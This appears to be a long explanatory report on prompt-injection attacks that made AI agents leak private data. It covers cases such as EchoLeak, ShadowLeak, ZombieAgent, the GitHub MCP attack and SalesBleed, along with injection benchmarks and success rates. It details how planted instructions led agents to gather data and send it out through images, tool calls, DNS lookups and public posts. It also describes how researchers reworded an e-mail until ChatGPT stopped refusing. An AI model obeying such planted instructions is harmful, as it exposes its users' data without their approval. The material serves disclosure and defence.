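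The researchers told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The researchers and Microsoft made the problem public on June 11. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft rated it critical and applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

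EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, according to *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The database still rated the possible loss of confidential data as high, but it assumed that the attack affects nothing beyond Copilot and changes no data.

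Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real target. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study drawn from public accounts, also reports no evidence of attacks.

Rehberger had taken data out of Bing Chat and ChatGPT through images two years before EchoLeak, which was itself a demonstration. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the change when they also say that EchoLeak turned prompt injection from a theoretical risk into a practical one. Ravia makes a narrower claim that holds up better, that earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the assistant to the malicious material or could get only certain kinds of data, while EchoLeak's material arrived by itself and could draw on anything in the context.

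Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft has since changed how Copilot handles outside content, so that it now strips the links and images its filter had missed. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside e-mails in some situations. Blocking those e-mails makes Copilot less useful, because an employee who asks what a customer wants needs it to read the customer's e-mail.

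For the display, they mainly recommend a CSP that permits only the domains the application needs, with no entries that cover every server under a domain. They also suggest loading any remaining outside images through a server that accepts only addresses the application has already approved. They did not test these measures, but the Teams server shows that a short list helps because each permitted domain adds services that someone has to check.

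### SearchLeak: cleaning the answer too late

A year after EchoLeak, researchers at the security company Varonis got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot in a similar way. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes their attack on Copilot's Enterprise Search, which answers questions by searching a company's mail, meetings and files.

The instructions were in a link, not in a document or e-mail that Copilot had found. Many search pages let a web address include a query so that people can share or save a search. Enterprise Search passed this query to the model as a request and ran it as soon as the page opened. If an employee clicked an attacker's link, the model received the attacker's instructions as though the employee had typed them.

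This makes SearchLeak different from the indirect prompt injection in EchoLeak. Even a model that could perfectly distinguish its user's requests from text in documents would have followed the instructions, because Copilot's own software had presented them as the user's request. A better defence would have been to show the employee the request and wait for them to submit it. The link also led to a real Microsoft website, so tools that check for suspicious domains would probably have let it through.

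The model searched the employee's mailbox and wrote an answer with an image in it. As a safeguard, Microsoft's Copilot software wrapped the answer in markup that made the browser treat everything inside as plain text, so an image reference would appear as a line of code instead of loading the image. But the software added the markup only after the model had finished writing.

Chat programs usually stream their answers, displaying words as the model produces them so the user doesn't have to wait. While Copilot was still streaming, the browser treated the image reference as a real image and requested it. The software then turned the reference into harmless text, but the browser had already sent the request. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two things happens first.

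The request still had to satisfy the CSP, which permitted images from Bing. Bing's search-by-image feature accepts the address of a picture anywhere on the web. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing's server then fetched the image from the attacker's server to analyse it. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery. It made Bing's server a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

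So the final step was the same as in EchoLeak, but with Bing instead of Teams. Bing's domains were already on the list that Ravia published in 2025. Removing one exploitable service from a permitted domain doesn't help if another permitted domain offers a similar one. Willison records that assistants from Salesforce and Superhuman have also leaked data through domains on their permitted lists.

The published demonstration stole the subject line of an e-mail. Companies often put one-time login codes in subject lines, and an attacker could use a code within minutes. Varonis says the same method could have exposed the text of e-mails, calendar entries and any files that Copilot could search on the employee's behalf.

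Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), released on June 4, lists SearchLeak as CVE-2026-42824. Varonis published its account on June 15, after Microsoft had fixed the problem on its servers. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but gave it a severity score of only 6.5. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* reported a separate score of 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database. But The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* lists 6.5 for both records and attributes this score to the need for the employee to click. It also reports that Microsoft had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw.

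Varonis recommends that developers clean each piece of an answer before the browser displays it. They could instead wait for the complete answer, but then users would not see the text as it is generated. Varonis also advises companies to check their permitted domains for any service that fetches addresses supplied by users.

### GitLab Duo: a cleaner built for another danger

Displaying an answer too early had already caused a leak in GitLab Duo, a programming assistant on GitLab, a site where companies keep their software projects. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* (May 2025) describes how its researchers hid instructions in a public project. When a programmer with access to a private project asked Duo an ordinary question about a file in the public one, Duo read code from the private project and put it in the address of an image. The programmer's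 browser then requested the image.

Duo displayed its answers line by line, before the structure of the whole answer was clear. As a result, the browser could treat part of an answer as HTML when it should have been plain text.

GitLab passed Duo's answers through DOMPurify, a widely used program for removing dangerous elements from web content. DOMPurify mainly protects against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs their own code in someone else's browser. An image can't run code, so DOMPurify leaves images in by default. That is sensible for most websites, but Duo's images were dangerous because a model with access to private code wrote their addresses.

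Legit Security reported the problem on February 12, 2025, and GitLab fixed it before the researchers published. Duo no longer displays images or forms that point to domains other than GitLab's own. GitLab told the researchers that it had also dealt with the prompt injection, but the change the researchers describe is to what Duo displays.

### Copilot Cowork: a message to oneself

An answer can leak data even when it appears outside the assistant's own window. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) shows a leak through messages that the agent Copilot Cowork sent to its own user. Cowork carries out office tasks in Microsoft 365 and can read nearly everything the user can. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks for permission before it sends an e-mail or posts a message in Teams. But PromptArmor found that Cowork didn't ask when the user was the only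 recipient, and that users had no setting to change this.

The exception was risky even though users were only messaging themselves, because the messages could include images from outside websites. When the user opened a message in Teams or Outlook, the program loaded the images, and the requests went to whoever ran those websites.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the planted instructions were in a skill, a file of instructions an agent follows to do a particular task. People often download skills from the internet. Five of this one's 81 lines were malicious. The user uploaded the skill and later asked Cowork to review their week's work. Cowork collected download links for the user's recent files and put them in the addresses of images in a Teams message. Anyone with a link could download the file without logging in, so the attacker could get whole files despite the limit on how much an address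 can hold.

Cowork never asked for approval. Its record of the task showed that it had sent a Teams message but not what the message contained. The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. It also worked when the researchers chose Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models that Cowork had been selecting from automatically. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly for recent documents and so leaked more of them. Five trials are too few for a precise success rate, and they all used the same skill, but they show that the stronger model gave no protection against this attack.

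Cowork can also run tasks on a schedule. People might automate a weekly review this way, and the leak could then happen every week even if nobody watched Cowork work, because the user would only have to open the message.

Companies can reduce the damage by blocking downloads from SharePoint, which prevents Cowork from getting these links. But employees can then view the affected files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in programs such as Word. PromptArmor attributes the leak to Cowork's design, not to a single bug. Cowork is meant to send its user a summary, and Teams is meant to display the pictures in a message, so a developer who examined only one of them might find nothing to fix. This chain would break if Cowork asked for approval before sending any message with outside content, or if Teams and Outlook didn't load outside images in messages that an agent wrote.

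### Link previews: a request without a click

In messaging apps, a link can send private data out without being clicked, just as an image can. To create a link preview, an app such as Slack or Telegram has to request the link's full address, which can contain the data. Link previews can also let planted instructions in.

Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, relayed an early warning from Rehberger about Slack and Discord. If planted text leads an agent to post a link with private data in its address, the app requests the link to create a preview as soon as the message arrives. The user doesn't need to click the link or even read the message. An agent's developers can prevent this in Slack by marking its messages so that Slack doesn't preview their links.

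The warning became more relevant as people began to talk to personal agents through their usual messaging apps. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, was exposed by default when used through Telegram. One line in OpenClaw's settings turns off link previews, and PromptArmor says the agent's messages then no longer send data to its test site. The user could still leak the data by clicking the link.

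An agent's developers may overlook this problem because their own software only sends a text message. The messaging app makes the request, sometimes from the messaging company's servers, so a CSP on the developers' website has no effect on it. The messaging company designed previews for links that people chose to share. PromptArmor wants messaging companies to let users turn off previews for individual chats, so that people could keep them in chats with friends but not in chats with agents.

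Turning off images and previews doesn't stop requests that the agent makes itself. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, which Microsoft patched in August 2026. The assistant sent out data by fetching a web page, so the chat window didn't have to load anything from the attacker.

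## How do an agent's own requests and tool calls send data out?

In the CoSnitch attack, Copilot fetched a web page itself, so the leak didn't depend on anything the chat window displayed. Nora's assistant leaked her budget in a similar way. The model outputs a request for a page and the harness fetches it, so the request comes from the computer running the harness. For an assistant used through a website, such as ChatGPT, that computer usually belongs to the provider. A coding assistant or desktop program often runs on the user's machine.

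Researchers call a leak browser-side, or client-side, when the user's browser or app makes the request, and server-side when the provider's servers make it. The difference affects who can notice and stop the leak.

### What changes when the provider makes the request

If Nora had been using her assistant at the office, her browser would have exchanged encrypted messages with the provider, as in any chat. The provider's data centre would have sent the request containing her budget directly to the reviewer's server, so the office firewall would have had nothing unusual to block or record. If the same data had left through an image, Nora's browser would have contacted the reviewer's server, and the firewall could at least have logged the connection.

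A leak through a tool call is also harder for the user to notice. The call happens while the model is still working, and its result goes back to the model. The final answer doesn't have to mention the call and rarely shows that data leaked.

Most fixes for leaks through images have no effect on tool calls. A CSP applies only in the browser, and removing images and links from the answer can't stop requests the agent makes through its tools.

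Every request passes through the provider's own systems, so a single rule there can protect all its users without an update to each app. But customers can't add such a rule themselves, so they have to rely on the provider.

### ShadowLeak

Deep Research, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in February 2025, reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web, and with both turned on, it meets all three conditions for a leak.

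Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how three researchers at the security company used this combination to get personal data out of a mailbox. They sent the user an e-mail that looked like a routine human resources message but contained instructions for the agent, which an attacker could hide from a human reader. Another e-mail in the mailbox contained an employee's name and home address.

The user then asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail for information about a new employee. The agent read both e-mails and followed the instructions planted in the researchers' e-mail, which the user had never opened. It opened a web address that contained the employee's details and pointed to a server the researchers controlled. The request came from OpenAI's servers, and the user did not see it.

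ChatGPT refused a plain instruction to send out personal data, and it refused again when the researchers presented the instruction as the user's own request. At one stage it searched the web for the suspicious address instead of opening it. The researchers kept revising the e-mail, and ChatGPT displayed some of its reasoning, which helped them see where each attempt had failed. Their final version worked every time in repeated tests.

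Radware doesn't say how many tests it ran, and all of them used an e-mail that the researchers had refined against this agent. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary planted e-mail would succeed. But a real attacker could refine an e-mail in the same way by testing it on their own ChatGPT account first.

OpenAI had relied mainly on the model's training and on a further layer that blocked some suspicious requests, but inconsistently. It had no fixed rule about where requests could go. ChatGPT already checked the addresses of images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages that Deep Research could open. Radware could therefore have the data sent directly to any server it chose, whereas the EchoLeak researchers had needed to find a Microsoft server that would pass their request along.

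Radware reported the problem on June 18, 2025, through Bugcrowd, which handles software flaw reports for other companies. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on September 3. The researchers published their account on September 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

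In The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, OpenAI confirmed receiving the report, and Radware said it had seen no real attacks. The researchers told The Record that such a leak leaves almost nothing for a business customer to detect. If they are right, the absence of customer reports is only weak evidence that no attack happened.

Radware demonstrated the leak only with Gmail, but Deep Research could also connect to shared files, calendars, chat messages and software projects. The researchers expect that text planted in any of these would work too. This is plausible because the agent opened the web address with the same tool regardless of where it had read the instructions.

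As a defence, Radware suggests removing hidden text from e-mails before the agent reads them, though it considers this much less effective than checking whether the agent's actions still fit the user's request. Radware sells a product for protecting agents, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. A customer can also check the agent's actions only if the provider shares a record of them.

### ZombieAgent

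According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI next restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as someone had supplied them. The attacker has to write the address before seeing the private data, so an unchanged address shouldn't be able to contain any. Anthropic applies a similar rule to Claude's tool for fetching pages.

Radware nevertheless found a way around the rule, and data again left from OpenAI's servers. The rule restricted what ChatGPT could put in an address, but ChatGPT could still contact a server the attacker chose.

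In one version of the attack, the instructions arrived by e-mail, and ChatGPT followed them when the user asked for help with anything in Gmail. In another, the user gave ChatGPT a file containing the instructions. The researchers also got data out by having the user's browser load images, but they found this less reliable and easier to block than having OpenAI's servers make the request.

ZombieAgent could also continue after the conversation in which it began. ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes about the user for use in later chats. The researchers shared a file whose instructions made ChatGPT save new rules in its memory. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before it answered each message, even in a new chat. OpenAI had tried to keep the memory feature separate from connected accounts such as Gmail, but the separation was incomplete.

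Deleting the file would not have removed the attacker's rules from ChatGPT's memory. The researchers showed that text planted in memory could do harm without sending anything out, for instance by changing a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice. They also showed that the attack could spread, because ChatGPT leaked e-mail addresses from the user's inbox and the attacker's server could then send the same malicious message to those addresses.

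Radware reported ZombieAgent on September 26, 2025. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack four days later, so Radware isn't the only source of evidence that it works. OpenAI fixed the problem on December 16, nearly 12 weeks after the report, and Radware (2026) announced the attack publicly on January 8.

### How one connector can meet all three conditions

ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent both sent data to a server the attacker controlled. An agent can also leak data by writing it somewhere the attacker can read, and the tools people connect to their agents often allow this.

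Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A company can make its service available to agents through an MCP server, a program that offers a set of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of inputs. The harness gives the descriptions to the model, and when the model makes a tool call, the harness passes it to the MCP server. The server carries out the action and returns the result, which goes into the model's context. Because all MCP servers use the same protocol, developers don't have to write new code to connect each agent to each service.

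GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software, provides one of these servers. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, describes the server as a separate open-source program that acts through the user's own GitHub account. It can therefore reach the user's private projects as well as the public ones.

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), two researchers used this access to leak private information. The user in their demonstration had several private projects and one public project, a simple Pac-Man game. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) in a public GitHub project, so the researchers filed one containing planted instructions.

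The user had connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop program, to the GitHub server and asked it to look at the open issues in the game. Claude 4 Opus read the researchers' issue and followed its instructions. It looked through the private projects and then opened a pull request, or proposed change, on the public one. The text, which anyone could read on GitHub, included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

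The attacker could get the private data by visiting a public page, without running a server or receiving a request. A rule that let the agent contact only GitHub would not have helped, because the data just had to move within GitHub, from a place that only the user could read to one that everyone could.

Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, points out that this one MCP server met all three conditions for a leak: it let the agent read private projects, brought in issues written by strangers, and could publish text. A user who connected only this server might not have considered it a dangerous combination, particularly as it came from GitHub itself.

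By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call, so a careful user could have stopped the leak. But Invariant Labs says, without giving figures, that many people approve all calls in advance and stop watching what the agent does. Even someone who checks each call might approve a pull request for a project they had just asked about, unless they read the text the agent planned to publish.

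Invariant Labs argues that GitHub couldn't fix the problem alone, because its server worked as designed. Whether it is safe to publish a piece of text depends on where the agent got it, and an MCP server that receives one tool call at a time may not have that information. The researchers therefore recommend a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits an agent to one project per session. Under this rule, the agent in their demonstration could have read the game project's issues but not the private projects. The rule would also block legitimate work that involves several projects, such as copying a fix from one to another.

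Users can get much of the same protection by giving the agent access only to the projects it needs. Invariant Labs agrees that this helps but finds fixed permissions too rigid for many tasks, and promotes its own software for setting more flexible rules.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would inspect tool calls involving public projects for secrets, such as passwords and access keys. This could stop an agent from publishing a key that gives an attacker access to other systems. But the check would probably have missed the most personal details in Invariant Labs' demonstration, such as a salary and a plan to move abroad, because they don't look like keys.

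### Other shared places

Customers can usually write to a company's support system and read the replies, so an attacker can use a support ticket both to give an AI agent instructions and to receive data. The security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack on Atlassian's MCP server in which instructions in a customer's ticket ran with the access of the employee who used the AI. If an agent with that access can also reply to the ticket, it can leak internal information in its reply.

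Companies also pass text between services automatically, which can make a stranger's message look like internal work. Companies that use Zendesk for support e-mail and Jira for developers' tasks often connect the two, so that a customer's e-mail becomes a Jira task. Willison describes how the security company Zenity Labs used this connection to attack Cursor, a coding assistant. When a developer asked Cursor to deal with a task created from an e-mail with planted instructions, it sometimes followed them, searched the company's code for a login token and sent the token to an outside website.

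Cursor replied that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only MCP servers that handle trusted content. That would rule out Jira for any company that has connected Jira to its support mailbox. The developer might not know about the connection, since the task appears in Jira alongside tasks that colleagues wrote.

Agents may put private material in public places even without an attacker. In *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies in new 'PixelLeak'* (September 2026), Fadilpašić reported that AI agents had left screenshots containing technology companies' sensitive data in the open, and described the agents as oblivious to privacy. Defences that look only for planted instructions would not stop this kind of mistake.

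### Atlassian Rovo with web search turned off

Rovo is an assistant from Atlassian. It can search Atlassian's Jira and Confluence (a service for internal documents), as well as other services that a company connects to it. Administrators can turn off Rovo's web search for their whole organisation, and might reasonably expect this to stop Rovo from contacting outside websites.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows how an AI agent can leak data by opening a web address. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a document that looked like a guide to managing a task list but contained hidden instructions. When the user asked Rovo to organise their Jira tickets, it searched Jira and Confluence, added what it found to a web address and opened that address. The attacker could then read the tickets and documents in their own server's logs.

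The leak worked even with web search turned off because that setting removed Rovo's search tool but left its separate tool for opening pages. The page-opening tool also didn't check whether Rovo had composed the address itself, a check OpenAI had added to ChatGPT after ShadowLeak.

Rovo didn't ask for approval before it opened the address. When the user returned to the chat, they saw suggestions for their tickets and no sign of the request, so someone who suspected a leak would have found no evidence of it by rereading the conversation.

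PromptArmor told Atlassian about the problem on May 23, 2026, and received a case number two days later. It wrote again on June 4 and July 29 but got no further response. It published its report on August 5, when the attack still worked. The Hacker News (2026) found no update to the report by August 8 and could not confirm a fix.

The Hacker News also questioned PromptArmor's description of the leak as zero-click, because the user had to upload the file and make a request. Both are ordinary uses of an assistant, so the leak does fit the usual meaning of the term. But an attacker would still have to get the file to the user and hope they gave it to Rovo. PromptArmor says instructions in support tickets or connected services would also work, which would remove that obstacle. However, it demonstrated the leak only with an uploaded file.

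Nobody else has confirmed that the leak works with web search turned off, but researchers at Varonis independently found another way to make Rovo send company data to an outside server. Their attack, RovoBlast, began with a link that filled in a request for Rovo, much as SearchLeak did with Copilot. After one click from a logged-in user, Rovo carried out the attacker's request using that user's access. The attack used Rovo's own browsing agent to send the data out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

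In one RovoBlast test, Rovo leaked a private access key from Confluence. Atlassian fixed that flaw on its servers on July 8, and the person who reported it checked the fix. Neither Varonis nor PromptArmor reported any real attacks. The Hacker News notes that neither company said whether the July fix also affected the leak through uploaded files.

Rovo is on by default in Atlassian's paid plans, but administrators can limit which apps and groups of employees have access to it. If a company uses several apps from the Jira family on one site and blocks Rovo in only one of them, Rovo's search and chat remain available through the others. Administrators can also reduce what each employee can read. Because Rovo can reach only what its user can, this limits how much can leak but doesn't prevent a leak.

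### SalesBleed and domain-name lookups

An agent or browser can send information out before it requests a page. To contact a server by name, a program first has to look up the server's numeric address through the domain name system (DNS). The program sends the name to a nearby DNS server, and if that server doesn't already have the address, it sends the query on to a server responsible for the domain. Whoever controls that second server can record the names in the queries it receives, so a lookup can reveal something to an attacker even if the program never receives a web page or image.

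*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes a leak of this kind in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building agents that work with customer records. Zenity Labs disclosed the leak on September 24, 2026, under the name SalesBleed.

The attack began like ForcedLeak a year earlier, with instructions that a stranger entered in a public enquiry form. In ForcedLeak, Salesforce still permitted a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered that domain, and the browser leaked data by loading an image from it. Salesforce corrected its list of permitted domains and added a safeguard called Trusted URLs, which was supposed to remove links and images that pointed to unapproved domains.

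SalesBleed showed that Trusted URLs could fail. When an employee asked Agentforce to process a stranger's enquiry, the agent followed instructions planted in it and read other customer records. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that the agent in Zenity's test setup could read the company's accounts as well as new enquiries. The agent then put company names, deal sizes and other details into an address that Trusted URLs failed to identify as unsafe. The attacker did not need to log in to Salesforce.

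Poireault says the data left through DNS in the last step, while Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, says the employee's browser sent it in a request for an image. They can both be right, because a browser normally has to look up a server's name before it can request an image from it. Either way, SalesBleed was a browser-side leak, unlike ShadowLeak, because the agent gathered the data with its tools and the employee's browser sent it out while displaying the answer.

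According to Antipov, Agentforce could display a notice that security policy had blocked the content even though the data had already left. The employee would have had good reason to think the safeguard had worked. Antipov compares this to a flaw in the coding tool Kiro that let data leave before the user pressed the button to allow it.

Zenity also got data out through Slack's previews of links that Agentforce posted. A separate flaw let the agent reply in Slack conversations without asking the employee or showing who had prompted the message. An outsider could use this flaw to send the employee's colleagues a phishing message from an agent they trusted.

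The planted enquiry stayed in the company's records, so the attack could work again each time an employee asked Agentforce about the enquiry. Like ZombieAgent, the attack was persistent, but it did not change the agent's memory.

Zenity reported the flaws to Salesforce on June 1. Poireault says the fix for Trusted URLs came on August 18, while 三村 and Antipov say Zenity confirmed it on August 19. By August 20, Slack messages showed who had prompted them, and by September 21 Agentforce asked for confirmation before taking risky actions in Slack. 三村 found no public evidence of real attacks.

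### Where each leak would leave a trace

Someone investigating a possible leak needs to know which computer made the request, because that determines where to look for a record. Even when the request came from a company's own network, the company's logs may not show what was sent. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a network log may show the server's name but not the rest of the address, where the data usually is. If the data passed through a service such as Teams or Bing, the log may show only a connection to Microsoft.

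The provider's own log of tool calls is usually the most useful record of requests sent from its servers. Atlassian lists audit logs among Rovo's features. Such a log would help with a leak like the one PromptArmor reported only if it included the full address Rovo opened, because the saved chat looked normal.

The table shows where to look, assuming that the relevant company keeps such logs.

| Way out | Who makes the request | What the user sees | Which log would record it |
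|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer (Bing Chat, ChatGPT) | The user's browser or app | A picture, a broken image or nothing noticeable | The network log at the user's workplace, if the user is on that network |
| Link preview (OpenClaw, SalesBleed in Slack) | The messaging app or its company's servers | A message with a link, perhaps with a preview | The messaging company's server log, or the user's network log if the app makes the request |
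| Domain-name lookup (SalesBleed) | The user's browser, through a DNS server | An ordinary answer or a notice about blocked content | The log of the DNS server that the browser uses |
| Page opened by the agent (ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent, Rovo) | The provider's servers | Usually just an ordinary answer | The provider's log of tool calls and outgoing requests |
| Text written to a public place (GitHub MCP) | The MCP server, through the user's account | A request for approval, unless the user has turned these off, and later the public text | The service's activity history and the harness's record of tool calls |

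## How often does this work, and has it been used against real people?

ShadowLeak worked every time in Radware's final tests, but only after the researchers repeatedly revised one e-mail to get past one agent. Such a demonstration shows that a leak is possible. To estimate how often agents obey planted instructions, researchers run many attacks under fixed conditions and count the successes. For one recent model, Claude Fable 5.1, published success rates range from under 0.1% to over 50%, depending largely on the attacker and the task.

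There is much less evidence about real victims. Thousands of public web pages contain instructions for AI, but very few of those instructions ask for private data. The companies and researchers who reported the best-known leaks knew of no victims.

### How a test works

A test needs an ordinary task, a planted instruction, a made-up secret and a way to check whether the agent leaked the secret. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that had one tool for searching a fictional company's documents and another for fetching web pages. The documents contained a secret about an invented project. The researchers asked the agent to summarise a blog post with hidden instructions to look up the secret and send it to their server.

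The server logged every request, with a separate label for each version of the attack. If the secret appeared in the log, the agent had leaked it, and the label showed which version had worked. The researchers reworded and disguised the instructions in many ways and tried each version once on each model.

Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of these tests, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in 28.3%, Claude 3 Haiku in 6.0%, and GPT-5 nano in none. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier and had no protection beyond their own training. Larger models were not consistently safer, since the largest Hermes 4 model leaked less often than the smaller one, but the largest Qwen3 model leaked more often than a much smaller one.

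These rates apply only to an agent that has already opened the attacker's page. Rall and colleagues sent the agent straight to the page, so they didn't have to get it into the agent's search results. A real attacker has to get the text to an agent that also has access to something worth stealing. Success rates in real use should be lower than in the test, unless the attacker can deliver the text directly, for instance by e-mail.

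A low score can also be misleading, because an agent that is too clumsy to carry out the attack gets the same score as one that refuses. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals separately in a test of 300 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. The open models tested never refused. One did slightly less harm than a smaller model from the same family in two categories, apparently because it got confused partway through.

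In twenty-five of these tasks, the agent could leak data without any attacker. For example, a user might ask it to forward a document to someone outside the company without realising that the document contains passwords. Two open models leaked data in 96% and 100% of these tasks. The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as a failure if any run caused harm, so these figures are higher than single-run rates would be. Testers should also run each task without the planted instruction, to avoid blaming an attacker for a leak the agent would have caused anyway.

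Ding and colleagues had no server log to settle most cases, so they had a language model judge them using written descriptions of what counted as harm. They compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 250 tasks for each of two agents. The agreement scores were 0.945 and 0.864, where 1 means perfect agreement. That is good agreement, but checking a server log for the secret leaves less room for error.

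Much of this work follows the pattern of two benchmarks from 2024. One of them, InjecAgent, has 1,054 cases in which the model receives a tool's response that already contains a planted instruction, and the tester checks whether the model calls the tools the attacker wanted. It scores data theft separately from direct harm, such as an unwanted payment. Data theft takes two steps because the agent has to obtain the data and then send it.

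AgentDojo tests agents on whole tasks in simulated services, including e-mail, banking and travel booking. It has 97 user tasks and 629 attack tests. After each run, software checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. Both results matter because an agent could avoid e-mail attacks by refusing to read any e-mail, but then it couldn't complete user tasks that require reading e-mail.

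By July 2026, OpenAI's latest models scored too well on the commonly used tests for those tests to reveal further progress, according to the company's *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI had therefore trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to find new attacks.

### Attacks from public competitions

People also devise new attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public red-teaming competitions in which participants write planted instructions to attack leading models. It built a benchmark from the results with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which cover coding, using tools and controlling a computer through its screen. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models.

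Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, reports that a single attempt against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust, at 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

Fable 5.1's low rate is based on five successes in 7,124 runs. Most of the successful attacks were in tasks where the agent controlled a computer through its screen. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 4.1% of those cases, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0% in tool use.

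The attackers wrote their attacks for other models, so they could not adapt them to Fable 5.1. Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because participants tailored their attacks to them. To make the comparison fairer, it reports only models that weren't targets. As a result, every rate in the comparison is for attacks written for other models, which are easier to resist than attacks written for the model being tested.

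The comparison between companies is also weakened by possible differences in safeguards. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their standard blocking classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests, but without their specific protections against planted instructions. It tested the other models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. This difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 1.0% versus 24%, but it could explain smaller gaps.

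The benchmark also doesn't give a separate rate for data theft, because it counts stealing private data together with destroying data, taking over systems and making unwanted payments. Anthropic breaks the results down by the kind of task the agent was doing, not by the harm the attacker intended.

Newer models have come out since. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days after Anthropic's, and Mowshowitz reviewed Fable 5.1's successor that November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

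### Results from OpenAI and outside testers

In OpenAI's own tests in August 2026, planted instructions succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The rate was slightly lower for two other versions, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator's rules, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. TechRepublic cautions that these percentages are success rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a product.

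According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol had resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded. The improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol may be real, but the two models' figures are comparable only if OpenAI used the same attacks and tasks for both. The gap between direct and indirect attacks is much larger than the improvement between models, and it appears in both reports.

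PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. However, PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits when models look vulnerable, and one success doesn't show that attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon are likely to work.

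These figures can't be used to rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tests use different models, tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts, so nobody can tell which difference caused a better score. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), a study of 14 models, addresses this with a method that isolates one variable at a time while still letting the attack adapt.

### When the attacker can practise

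Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security. A model may resist every attack on the list and still fail against a new one. Anthropic therefore also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan that learns from its earlier attempts. For the browser tests, Anthropic used attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

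The table shows results for Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's specific protections against planted instructions. Anthropic didn't score data theft separately in any of these tests.

| Test | Number of attempts | How the attacker prepared | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
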